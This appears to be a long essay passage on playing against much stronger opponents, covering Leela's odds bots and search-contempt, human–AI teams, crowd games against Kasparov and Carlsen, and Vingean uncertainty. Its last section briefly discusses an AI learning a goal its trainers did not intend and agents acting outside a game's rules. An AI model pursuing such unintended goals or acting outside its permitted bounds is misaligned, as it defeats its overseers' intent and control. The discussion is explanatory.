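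The two-knight figure is even less reliable. Three of the five games were against 12- and 13-year-olds, and a computer crash turned one game into a draw. The measured performance was 1743, but in their report the organisers guess that an established adult would need a rating closer to 2000 to break even.

Xiong may have won the prize without being better than even against the queen-for-knight bot. If draws are ignored, a player with exactly even chances would score at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five. Several other strong players had also tried and failed before him, and when a contest ends at the first success, the winner will tend to have scored better than he usually would. The bot's overall performance rating is better evidence because it includes the failed attempts, but it ranges from 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale to 3036 on Chess.com's.

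Chess programmer Christopher Whittington argued in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz and bullet results prove nothing because humans make silly errors at that speed, and he asked for games of at least 30 minutes. Kaufman replied that titled players are reluctant to play long games for small prizes, and that undetectable cheating becomes easier as the time limit grows. He expected the bots to perform several hundred points worse in long games. Leela's results in Jerusalem partly address the objection, since it won most of its rook-odds games there against people with 90 minutes each, but nobody has run a comparable event for queen odds or with elite grandmasters.

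The figures also go out of date quickly. An early project post, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, put the queen-for-knight bot's performance at about 2250 on lichess in rapid games. By March 2026, it was about 2860 in blitz. Faster games account for some of that rise, but the bots have also improved a lot. According to *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, the bot for larger handicaps was originally expected to be about even with players rated 2400 on lichess when it gave up one knight. By July 2025, it was easily beating them after giving up both knights.

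## How a stronger player wins from a losing position

Leela won most of its rook-odds games in Jerusalem, although a chess player who starts without a rook loses against perfect play. Every move loses against such play, so an engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing a move that is hard to answer over one that is easy to answer.

In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Brunetti and Kaufman (2024) discuss a position where Black can either give up a rook or make a king move that allows a brilliant forced checkmate. Brunetti asks how the king move can be better when it lets White win at once. Kaufman replies that White is sure to take the rook, while even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate. A 1% chance of saving the game with the king move is better than a 0.001% chance after giving up the rook, though a perfect opponent would win either way.

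To tell such moves apart, a player needs an opponent model, a set of assumptions about which moves, including mistakes, the other side will make. *Opponent Models in Games* (Donkers and van den Herik, 2004) gives an example from tic-tac-toe. Many children learn to complete a line if they can, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise take the centre, and otherwise take a corner. A first player who knows that the opponent follows these rules can start in a corner, let the opponent take the centre, and then take the opposite corner. The opponent then takes a third corner, which threatens a line. By blocking that line, the first player creates two threats at once and wins. A perfect opponent would take a side square instead and draw, which is the best result the first player could get against such an opponent anyway.

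### What an ordinary search assumes

The classic method for game programs is minimax, which goes back to John von Neumann in 1928. The program looks ahead through the possible moves, scores the positions at the end, and works backwards, picking the highest score when it is to move and the lowest when the opponent is. Minimax scores a move as a loss whether it leaves the opponent one winning reply among thirty or thirty winning replies.

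Minimax assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply. Carmel and Markovitch (1994) point out in *The M\* Algorithm* that a minimax program therefore plays the same way against a novice as against an expert. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the assumption is appropriate for perfect play but less so when programs rely on approximate evaluations, because the opponent may judge positions differently.

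Leela's search is more forgiving, at least at first. It adds one position at a time, guided by a neural network like KataGo's. Each addition counts as a visit to the moves that led there, and a move's score is the average over its visits. The search spreads its early visits over many plausible replies, including bad ones. Later visits go mostly to the replies that have scored best for the side making them, so the average gets closer to the minimax score.

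This is why searching more positions eventually made Leela worse at odds chess. When Leela considers a trap with only one good reply, which is hard to find, most early visits go to replies that fall into the trap, so the trap scores well. After thousands of visits, nearly all go to the good reply, and Leela rejects the trap. Joshi (2025) reports in *Search-contempt* that the developers had to limit the search to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

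### Contempt

The Leela project's first remedy was contempt, a setting that makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the program adjusts those estimates for a rating difference entered by the user. This makes the engine more likely to choose tense positions, in which a stronger player has more chances to outplay a weaker one. For knight odds, the developers suggested a playing level of 2700 and an advantage of 250 points.

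Contempt has two weaknesses as an opponent model. It relies on a rating difference, which doesn't specify which mistakes the opponent will make. It also leaves the network's own move suggestions unchanged, and ordinary networks had learned from games that began with all the pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse as more pieces were missing. Missing bishops caused the most trouble, because the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there and neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence created.

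### Networks trained at odds

Volunteers then trained existing Leela networks further on odds games. Marcogio9 explains that in the first batch, Leela with contempt gave knight odds to an engine that imitated strong human players. Kolby Mcgowan, replying to Kaufman's announcement of the millionth game, adds that the sides never switch colours in these games. The network therefore learns to play well from behind with one colour and like a human with the other, so the search can look for moves that humans tend to answer badly. Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Training from scratch would have taken millions.

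The training opponent has to make the kinds of mistakes humans make, which a weakened engine doesn't do. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human moves on lichess with those of Stockfish limited to various search depths. Stockfish chose the human's move 33% to 41% of the time, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. An engine weakened until it loses as often as a beginner can therefore still make different mistakes. The Leela volunteers instead used networks trained on human games. In his post on Nakamura's rook-odds match, Kaufman says that giving odds to such a network seems to produce much the same results as giving them to a human of equal strength.

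### Search-contempt

A better network didn't fix the problem with long searches. Joshi's solution, which he calls search-contempt, went into the odds bots in February 2025. It changes the search only at positions where the opponent is to move. Once such a position has had a set number of visits, the search freezes each reply's share of visits. If the hidden answer to a trap has had two of the first ten visits, it will get about a fifth of all later ones, however good it turns out to be.

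Leela can then search deeply for the best way to punish likely mistakes without assuming the opponent will see everything Leela finds. *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* (Kaufman, 2025) explains that longer searches had been hurting results by finding too many good moves for the human.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
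|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Using 25 times as many positions cut the win rate from 35% to 25% with ordinary search, but raised it from 58% to 82% with search-contempt. If we treat these percentages as scores, the best search-contempt result is about 370 Elo points above the best ordinary one. Joshi puts the gain against humans online at about 150 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the conditions differed, but a gain against one fixed opponent may well shrink against people, whose mistakes are more varied.

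The freezing limit also caused Leela to make some blunders. Mcgowan explains that a later version divides its visits between ordinary search and the frozen replies, with the frozen share growing as the search continues. Even this version stops trying tricks if it searches for long enough. One idea for fixing that, taken from the attack on KataGo, is to have a human-like network run its own search for each of the opponent's replies, without access to anything Leela's search had found.

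### A game at knight odds

The bots avoid even trades. Kaufman considers this right against any opponent, because trades help the side with more material. Other habits are aimed at humans. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsens its position, and choosing strange pawn structures that few people have experience with. An opponent of Leela's strength would probably punish the retreat.

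Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, annotates a blitz game from March 2024, when the Leela bot still relied on contempt. Leela played White without its queen's knight against an opponent with a lichess rating of 2354. On move 5 it offered a second sacrifice, a pawn, which Black cautiously declined. Leela then offered to trade bishops, breaking the usual rule that the side behind in material should avoid trades. Sadler explains that Leela often exchanges pieces if doing so makes the opponent's remaining pieces less active, so that Leela's pawns can restrict them.

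By move 19, Leela could have won back its missing piece by taking a knight, which Black was willing to give up for a pawn to free the position. Leela castled instead, and the knight had to retreat. Sadler comments that the bind was worth more than the material. One of Black's rooks then went deep into Leela's position, and Leela trapped it with a quiet king move on move 28. Black gave up the rook for a knight, which reduced Leela's deficit from three points to one by the traditional count. Black's other rook and remaining knight were stuck defending, and Leela won nine moves later.

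In slow games, the stronger player comes back more gradually. Leela Chess Zero reports that few of Leela's rook-odds wins in Jerusalem came from obvious blunders. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage bit by bit until a serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then won through the opponent's further small errors. The developers have since made the bots search more positions once the game is no longer objectively lost, because the bots depend less on tricks from then on.

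### When a worse move is worth playing

Jansen (1992) observes in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* that a player who hopes to get more from a position than its true value is counting on the opponent's mistakes, and so has some model of the opponent, perhaps without realizing it.

Suppose a player deliberately makes an inferior move that loses c, inviting a mistake that would lose the opponent m. If the move raises the chance of that mistake by d, the player gains on average when d × m is greater than c. A player who gives up half a pawn for a chance to win a knight, worth three pawns, gains on average if this raises the chance of the blunder by more than one-sixth, or about 17 percentage points. Since d can't exceed 1, the inferior move must lose less than the mistake it invites, which is the first rule Jansen derives from a more detailed model.

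Jansen tested this in the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, where a computer can look up the best move in every position. The side with the queen normally wins but has to play accurately. Four people and a chess program played the queen's side, and Jansen's programs defended with the rook. One program always chose a move that delayed defeat as long as possible, and broke ties by picking the move that left the opponent the fewest good replies. Another could choose a move that brought defeat up to four moves closer if its opponent model predicted that the human would make a mistake. That model was based on the assumption that people like to give check and to attack the rook.

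The players made larger errors against the speculative program. Their average move put the win 1.36 moves further away than the best move would have, compared with 0.99 against the other program. But the speculative program's own concessions more than cancelled this gain, so the players' net loss was only 0.94. The program had correctly identified positions that people find difficult, but it conceded too much to reach them. Jansen lowered the limit on deliberate errors to three moves in the next version and one in the version after that.

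### Exploiting an opponent and being unexploitable

Rock-paper-scissors shows the general trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable. A player who chooses each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone, so this strategy neither exploits opponents nor can be exploited by them. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses every round.

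Most of the best-known game programs are designed to be unexploitable. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. In one position, Obscuro has a gamble that wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent, but leaves it three points of material behind if it fails. The gamble is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a quiet endgame would probably win more often against a much weaker one. Obscuro doesn't try to model its opponent, so it may do less well against weak players than a program built to exploit them.

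At the other extreme, the adversary that beat KataGo exploits one opponent's flaws almost perfectly but loses to amateurs. Leela's odds bots are in between because they model human players in general. A player who starts a rook down has little to lose by taking risks.

### When the opponent model is wrong

Donkers and van den Herik describe two ways a program's opponent model can backfire. The program can mispredict the opponent's moves, or it can overrate a position that the opponent judges correctly. In the second case, the program will steer towards the bad position even if its opponent model is accurate.

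Joshi's paper gives an example of this from a game Leela played against itself with a very low freezing limit. The position was level, and the best move was a quiet rook move. Search-contempt chose a pawn advance instead, because the network rated the resulting position as about equal. That position's true value was −0.82, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Such a move might be a reasonable gamble for a player who is already losing, but here it turned a level position into a losing one.

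The odds bots also misjudge how strong their opponents are, which is why Leela allowed early draws against weaker players in Jerusalem in games it would probably have won. *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, a forum discussion, explains why the developers hadn't given the bot its opponent's rating. Many strong players have no lichess rating at slower speeds, so they appear with a nominal 1500. The human does know the bot's rating and can aim for a draw.

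Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a lichess rating of 2082, reports in the discussion below Kaufman's post that he played three blitz games against the same bot just after Nakamura lost his rook-odds match, and drew them all. He blocked the position with pawns and waited. In the longest game, he spent more than 90 of his 125 moves shuffling his king between two squares. The bot never broke through, probably because its tricks depend on an opponent who tries to make progress. The three draws gave Restrepo a 50% score, better than Nakamura's 32%, but he got it by giving up nearly any chance of winning with his extra rook.

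An opponent can also exploit the bot's style without settling for draws. Navara played through more than 250 of the knight-odds bot's games before he beat it in March 2024. Sadler lists the five rules Navara adopted: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses, and watch the clock.

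## Whether weaker partners or larger numbers close the gap

A player who can't beat a much stronger one might still be useful as a partner, or might match the stronger player by joining forces with many others. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman believes both. After losing to Assi, he offers to team up with him, and he thinks four top-tier players together could crush anybody.

### Comparative advantage

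Humman supports his offer with the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Humman takes it to mean that a helper always improves the result. Tessa corrects him with the example of two countries that make sausages and buns.

| | Time per sausage | Time per bun |
|---|---|---|
| Country without machines | 1 hour | 2 hours |
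| Country with machines | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

The country with machines makes sausages 30 times faster than the other country and buns 120 times faster, but both gain if it trades one bun for one of the other country's sausages. The country with machines spends one minute making the bun and gets a sausage that would have taken it two minutes. The other country spends an hour making the sausage and gets a bun that would have taken it two hours. This works because the country with machines could make two buns in the time it takes to make a sausage, while the other country could make only half a bun. Both gain at any exchange rate between half a bun and two buns per sausage.

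The gain to the stronger side is small, though. If the country without machines works a 60-hour week, it can sell 60 sausages, which saves its partner one hour. If shipping and inspecting a sausage takes the buyer more than a minute, the buyer is better off making its own. And if the buyer's machines became ten times faster, the saving would fall to six seconds per sausage, while shipping and inspection might take as long as before. So the larger the gap, the more easily the time spent on shipping and inspection can exceed the time saved.

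Tessa argues that this is what would happen to Assi. Explaining a chess question to Humman would take him longer than answering it himself, and some of Humman's answers would be so bad that Assi would have to redo the work. She also doubts that the law applies to chess, because it concerns goods that each side can make separately, and the decisions in a chess game are hard to separate.

### The case for lasting human roles

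A more careful argument than Humman's starts from scarcity. As long as computing power is limited, an hour of it spent on one job isn't available for another, so its owners should use it where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people, even work that machines would do better. One reader of the tale says people at Google DeepMind seriously offer comparative advantage as a reason to expect AI to turn out fine.

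Tessa answers that the stronger side may have better options than trade. If ants could talk and work reliably, she says, people would probably hire them, but only because nobody can build better ants that work for free. She also points out that settlers in America gained more by taking land than they would have by trading with the people who lived there. Ricardo's law compares trade with no trade. It doesn't guarantee the weaker side a wage it can live on, or prevent the stronger side from taking what it wants.

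Another reason to expect lasting roles is that most work is less self-contained than chess. Assi tells Humman that Humman must know many things Assi doesn't, just not about chess. In the comments on avturchin's *gwern about centaurs*, a reader objects that you can't generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. The writer Gwern replies that the economist Tyler Cowen and Garry Kasparov made exactly that generalisation when human-engine teams were still winning.

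### The rise and decline of human–engine teams

Kasparov introduced chess with engine assistance in 1998, in a match against Veselin Topalov that ended 3–3. From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments allowed teams with any mix of humans and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, won the first event with three computers, beating teams that included strong grandmasters. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* describes a machine that reached the knockout stage without human help, where a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it.

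The amateurs can't have contributed much ordinary chess skill. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human's main job was to decide which program to trust when several disagreed. Here a weaker agent improved a stronger one's results through a different skill.

The advantage was already shrinking in 2007, when a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the qualifier for the sixth event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by Kenneth Regan, who helped develop intrinsic ratings, compares 850 freestyle performances with about as many by engines alone from the same years. The freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for matching the moves of a 2013 version of Stockfish, but their average error per move was slightly higher than the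 engines'. In 2017, an engine won a major freestyle event and the best human–engine team came third. Marginal Revolution notes that choosing between engines has become useful again because today's engines work on different principles, but that a program now makes the choice.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, gave people the best chance to add something to the engines' play. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he did this before neural-network engines arrived. In one game, engines recommended castling and keeping an extra pawn, but the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to find. He later won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. In another game from that final, he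 spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a single pawn. The rest of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was still drawn.

In the next final, which ended in August 2025, the players drew 126 games. The other ten were wins only because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died. The *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists ten joint champions. The draws show that nobody in the final could turn useful human suggestions into wins. They don't prove that the humans contributed nothing, because if perfect play leads to a draw and the engines are already close to it, even a useful suggestion couldn't produce a win.

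### Choosing between a human's move and an engine's

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated a "manager" that picked between two chess programs' moves when they disagreed. One program was Maia, trained to imitate human moves, at a rating of about 1900. The other was a version of Leela that played without searching ahead.

In the first test, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Maia alone scored 40% against a fixed opponent and Leela alone scored 35%. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored up to 50%. It scored 54%, about 100 Elo points above Maia alone, when the manager was a network that had learned only which player to rely on in each kind of position. The engine probably did worse because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela would.

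Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. Both managers still produced a gain at the smallest gap, but not at the two larger ones. A manager that could simulate the opponent's actual replies produced a considerable gain even in the most unequal team. It seldom picked Maia's move, but those choices mattered a lot. So Maia still suggested some good moves at the larger gaps, but neither manager that could be used in a real game could identify them.

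### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

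Overall, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, using an AI that was equally accurate on each, and got opposite results on two of them.

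| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The loss therefore comes from people overruling an AI that was right more often than they were. Someone who always accepted the AI's answers on the hotel reviews would have scored 73%. The results are weaker evidence about arrangements like the one Humman proposed, in which the stronger partner would decide and could ignore bad advice.

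Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference, but the type of task did. Combinations showed a performance loss when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but not when they had to create something (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. Without the outliers, the shortfall was 0.20. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is closer to the situation Ricardo's law describes.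 Dividing the task may not be the cause, since the experiments also differed in other ways. Because peer review takes time, many of the studies tested AI systems weaker than today's.

### Hand-and-brain chess

The drawback of working together is clear in hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner (the "brain") names a type of piece and the other (the "hand") chooses a move with it. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club players, rated from 400 to 2200, each play a game with Maia as a partner. The players chose their own role on every move and weren't told that Maia played at a rating of 1500. Each pair's opponent was a program rated close to the human player's level.

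The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. Their 71% score suggests that Maia may have helped, but 21 games is a small sample, the players always had White, and Maia was stronger than many of them. The study didn't test whether the teams were better than Maia alone.

Players switched roles on about a third of their moves. After a switch, their team's next move lost 0.79 pawns on average, compared with 0.60 when they kept the same role. Switching may not have caused this, since people may switch when they are already unsure what to do. In interviews, one player called being the brain "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and also guessing what Maia would do with it. Another began restricting Maia's choices after it lost a knight, and one became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Yang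 reports on an earlier stage of the study. Its eight players didn't feel part of a team because Maia's intentions differed from theirs, it gave no feedback, and choosing a role every move was tiring.

The stronger partner can adapt somewhat to the weaker one. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested several strong chess programs as partners that chose which type of piece Maia, a weaker program, had to move. Only the one designed to minimise Maia's expected mistakes led Maia to choose better moves than it would have chosen alone.

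### Kasparov and Carlsen against the World

In 1999 Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. His opponents chose each move by plurality vote. Four young players hired for the game recommended moves, and participants could discuss the position on a public message board and consult chess programs. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

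Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American and one of the World's four advisers, organised much of its analysis, and the voters followed her recommendations for most of the game. The World's strength therefore didn't come mainly from the number of votes. On move 58, her recommendation reached the organisers too late for voters to see it, and the World chose a different move, which made Kasparov's win easier.

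In 2025, about 143,000 people played as the World against Magnus Carlsen on the website Chess.com. They again voted on every move, and each side had 24 hours per move. The game was freestyle chess, here meaning that the pieces behind the pawns started in shuffled positions, so memorised openings were little use. Chess.com bans engine help, though it couldn't monitor every voter. The World drew after 32 moves by giving check repeatedly until the same position had occurred three times. Viswanathan Anand had beaten nearly 70,000 people in a similar game the year before.

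One loss and one draw are too few games to rate the World team, but a draw with Carlsen is far better than the average voter could expect playing alone.

### When voting and discussion help

The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is slightly more likely than not to pick the better of two moves, independently of the others, the majority of a large group is nearly always right. But if each of 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Shoresh and Loewenstein note that voting is therefore a poor method for very unequal teams.

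With many possible moves, the best one can win the vote without a majority. If 30% of 50,000 voters find it and no other move gets more than 25%, the World will play it. But if 31% prefer a tempting mistake, the World will almost certainly play the mistake. With this many voters, who happens to vote hardly affects the result, so tripling the number of similar voters would change almost nothing.

Shared errors also limit what a group gains by averaging estimates, such as forecasts or evaluations of a position. If n people's errors have the same variance and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is

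r + (1 − r)/n

times one person's. With r = 0.1, this never falls below a tenth, however many people join. A million such people are no more accurate than ten whose errors are independent.

Discussion can do better than voting, because one person who finds a strong move can show it to everyone else. Jones mentions a toy model in which the player with the best idea wins. In that model, a group that always recognised its best idea would gain 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in size, so 50,000 players rated 1400 would together play at about 3280, more than 400 points above Kasparov's rating at the time. The World was clearly not that good, probably in part because most voters couldn't tell which idea was best. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite an experiment in which groups failed at problems that some of their members had solved, because the right answer was hard to check and the others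 voted it down. In chess, a quiet move that pays off 30 moves later is harder to check than a forced checkmate, which is easy to confirm once somebody points it out.

Strong agents can share errors too. A thousand copies of the original KataGo, voting on each move, would still be vulnerable to the ring attack because they would all misjudge the same position. An amateur who had studied the attack could point out the threat.

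## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

In 2025, about 143,000 people played a chess game against Magnus Carlsen by voting on each move. Few of them could have reliably predicted his moves, but almost all could have predicted that he would beat them one-on-one. Forecasts about much stronger agents usually cover the outcome but not the steps that lead to it.

### Vinge's principle

The idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him recalling that he tried something similar and got a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

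Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns this into an argument about games. A chess player who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So anyone who plays worse can't always predict its moves. The principle covers only games too complicated for perfect play, and only predictions the weaker agent makes without a machine's help.

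A weaker agent can be sure of the result a more capable agent will reach while being unsure of the actions it will take. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had built it to.

We can measure both kinds of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. If ten moves seem equally likely, an observer is missing log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, about the next move. If the stronger player wins with probability p, the observer is missing this many bits about whether that player will win:

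H = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

The uncertainty about the result is 1 bit when the stronger player has a 50% chance of winning, 0.44 bits at 91% and about 0.01 bits at 99.9%. As the skill gap grows, this uncertainty almost disappears, while the uncertainty about the next move can stay at 3.3 bits.

The comparison makes the observer's prediction of the result look slightly better than it is, because a question with two possible answers can never involve more than one bit of uncertainty. But the observer has still removed 99% of the uncertainty about the result and none about which of the ten moves comes next.

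### Identical forecasts of the moves, opposite results

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what he can mean by calling Kasparov a better player than an ordinary grandmaster. He is a weak player, so he would guess the same next move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who would win.

He makes the point more sharply in *Expected Creative Surprises*. Suppose he writes down, for every chess position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and a computer then chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, his forecast of the computer's move is the same as his forecast of Kasparov's, but he expects to beat the computer easily and to lose to Kasparov.

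Suppose a game has five critical positions, each with ten moves that look equally good to an observer, only one of which keeps the win. The observer gives every move a 10% chance, whoever is playing. An expert finds the right move all five times, while a random player does so once in 100,000 games. The observer's probabilities don't reflect that the expert's choice depends on which move is actually good.

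One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom without knowing its path, yet we don't consider gravity intelligent. Another replied that someone who knew the chance of each bounce could calculate from those chances alone that the ball will reach the bottom. An observer who did the same calculation with Yudkowsky's probabilities for Kasparov's moves would wrongly predict that Kasparov loses. To predict that he wins, the observer also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

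### What the forecast needs

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. His confidence depends on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, being able to plan a route, and knowing the city. Predicting the result of a contest this way requires the observer to know the agent's goal, have evidence of its skill in that domain, have reason to think that skill can affect the result, and know that nobody will act outside the assumed rules.

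In a chess tournament the players' goal is usually obvious, but a father playing his six-year-old may be trying to lose. For AI systems that learn, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that knowing the goal is the hard part. If we define a system's goal by what it tends to do, we can't know the goal until we can predict the behaviour. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned something other than what its trainers intended. Their example is a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. Outside the labyrinth, with access to paint, it might start painting the ground red, and do so more thoroughly if it were better at planning, because it had learned to prefer red floors.

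An observer who doesn't know the goal can sometimes infer part of it. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that its builders were highly intelligent and that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. If an agent's past actions have all had one effect, we might expect its future actions to have it too.

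To predict that an agent will succeed, we need evidence of its skill in the relevant domain. The friend may be an excellent driver in his own town and still get lost in this one. The evidence also has to cover the kind of opponent the agent will face. KataGo's record against ordinary players justified near certainty that it would win, but that forecast failed badly against an adversary trained to beat it.

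Skill also can't affect the result of a fair coin toss, or of tic-tac-toe against someone who plays perfectly. A big enough handicap can similarly keep the better player from winning, so the observer needs to know the starting position as well as who is playing.

### Rich domains and actions outside the rules

Predicting the winner requires assuming that nobody will act outside the rules, which is easy to overlook. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that aren't in the rule book, such as annoying the opponent, switching pieces while the opponent isn't looking, bribing the referee, or drugging or shooting the opponent. These options can make a forecast wrong whichever player it favors. For example, a grandmaster who would win 99.9% of fair games against a novice is much less likely to win if the novice has a gun.

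*rich domain*, a short reference article, defines a domain as rich, relative to an observer's intelligence, to the extent that it has too many irregular possibilities for the observer to search for all the best strategies, and its known workings don't let the observer easily rule out particular events. The article ranks some examples from narrow to rich: tic-tac-toe as a logical game, then chess and Go as logical games, then tic-tac-toe played in the real world, then the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because its players can do things other than place noughts and crosses.

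Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if an observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A top chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might play. But the novice knows that the program can only output moves, and so can be sure, without understanding chess, that it won't reach out and upset the board.

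A stronger form applies when the agent knows facts the observer doesn't, so the observer couldn't recognise a winning strategy even after seeing it. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person might think of running cold river water over the walls, but couldn't tell that the sketch described a better solution.

An observer can still rule out some things in a rich domain. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the argument that we understand the molecular basis of chemistry well enough to believe that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. The opposing argument is that people in the 10th century were also confident about what was possible, and would have been wrong about much of the 20th. Such limits are most convincing where people have tested the underlying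 laws precisely, and much less so for something like human psychology, where people keep finding new ways to influence each other.

### Weaker agents are also unpredictable

Repeatedly surprising an observer is not enough to show that an agent is more capable. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* points out that an opponent who picks legal moves at random is just as hard to predict, yet one can still be confident that the random player will lose.

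Weak agents can also be unpredictable because they search in unfamiliar places. *rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and error, which was supposed to produce a clock circuit but instead wired its transistors into a radio. The program was far less capable than an engineer, but engineers wouldn't have thought to look for that design. KataGo's adversary, which loses to amateurs, is another example.

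An agent does not need to be clever for its result to be predictable and its actions unpredictable. Another reader gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. We know what the temperature will be this evening, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

Even strong agents have trouble predicting the moves of weaker ones. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, no version of Stockfish or Leela matched more than 46% of the moves of players rated 1100 to 1900, and even Maia matched only a little over 52%.

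### How much of a stronger player's play is predictable

Vinge's argument depends on the word "always". When a player in check has only one legal reply, a beginner can predict it as well as anyone. Yudkowsky also expects that Kasparov won't make a move that lets his opponent checkmate him on the next turn. He is less sure that Kasparov won't leave his queen open to capture, because Kasparov may have a reason for the sacrifice that Yudkowsky can't see.

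According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Stockfish's choice matches the move of a player rated 1100 about 35% of the time. Such a player could therefore predict Stockfish's move in about a third of positions by guessing that it would match their own. This reduces the uncertainty only slightly. If there are ten candidate moves, the uncertainty is 3.3 bits when all are equally likely, and 3.0 bits when one has a 35% chance and the others share the rest equally.

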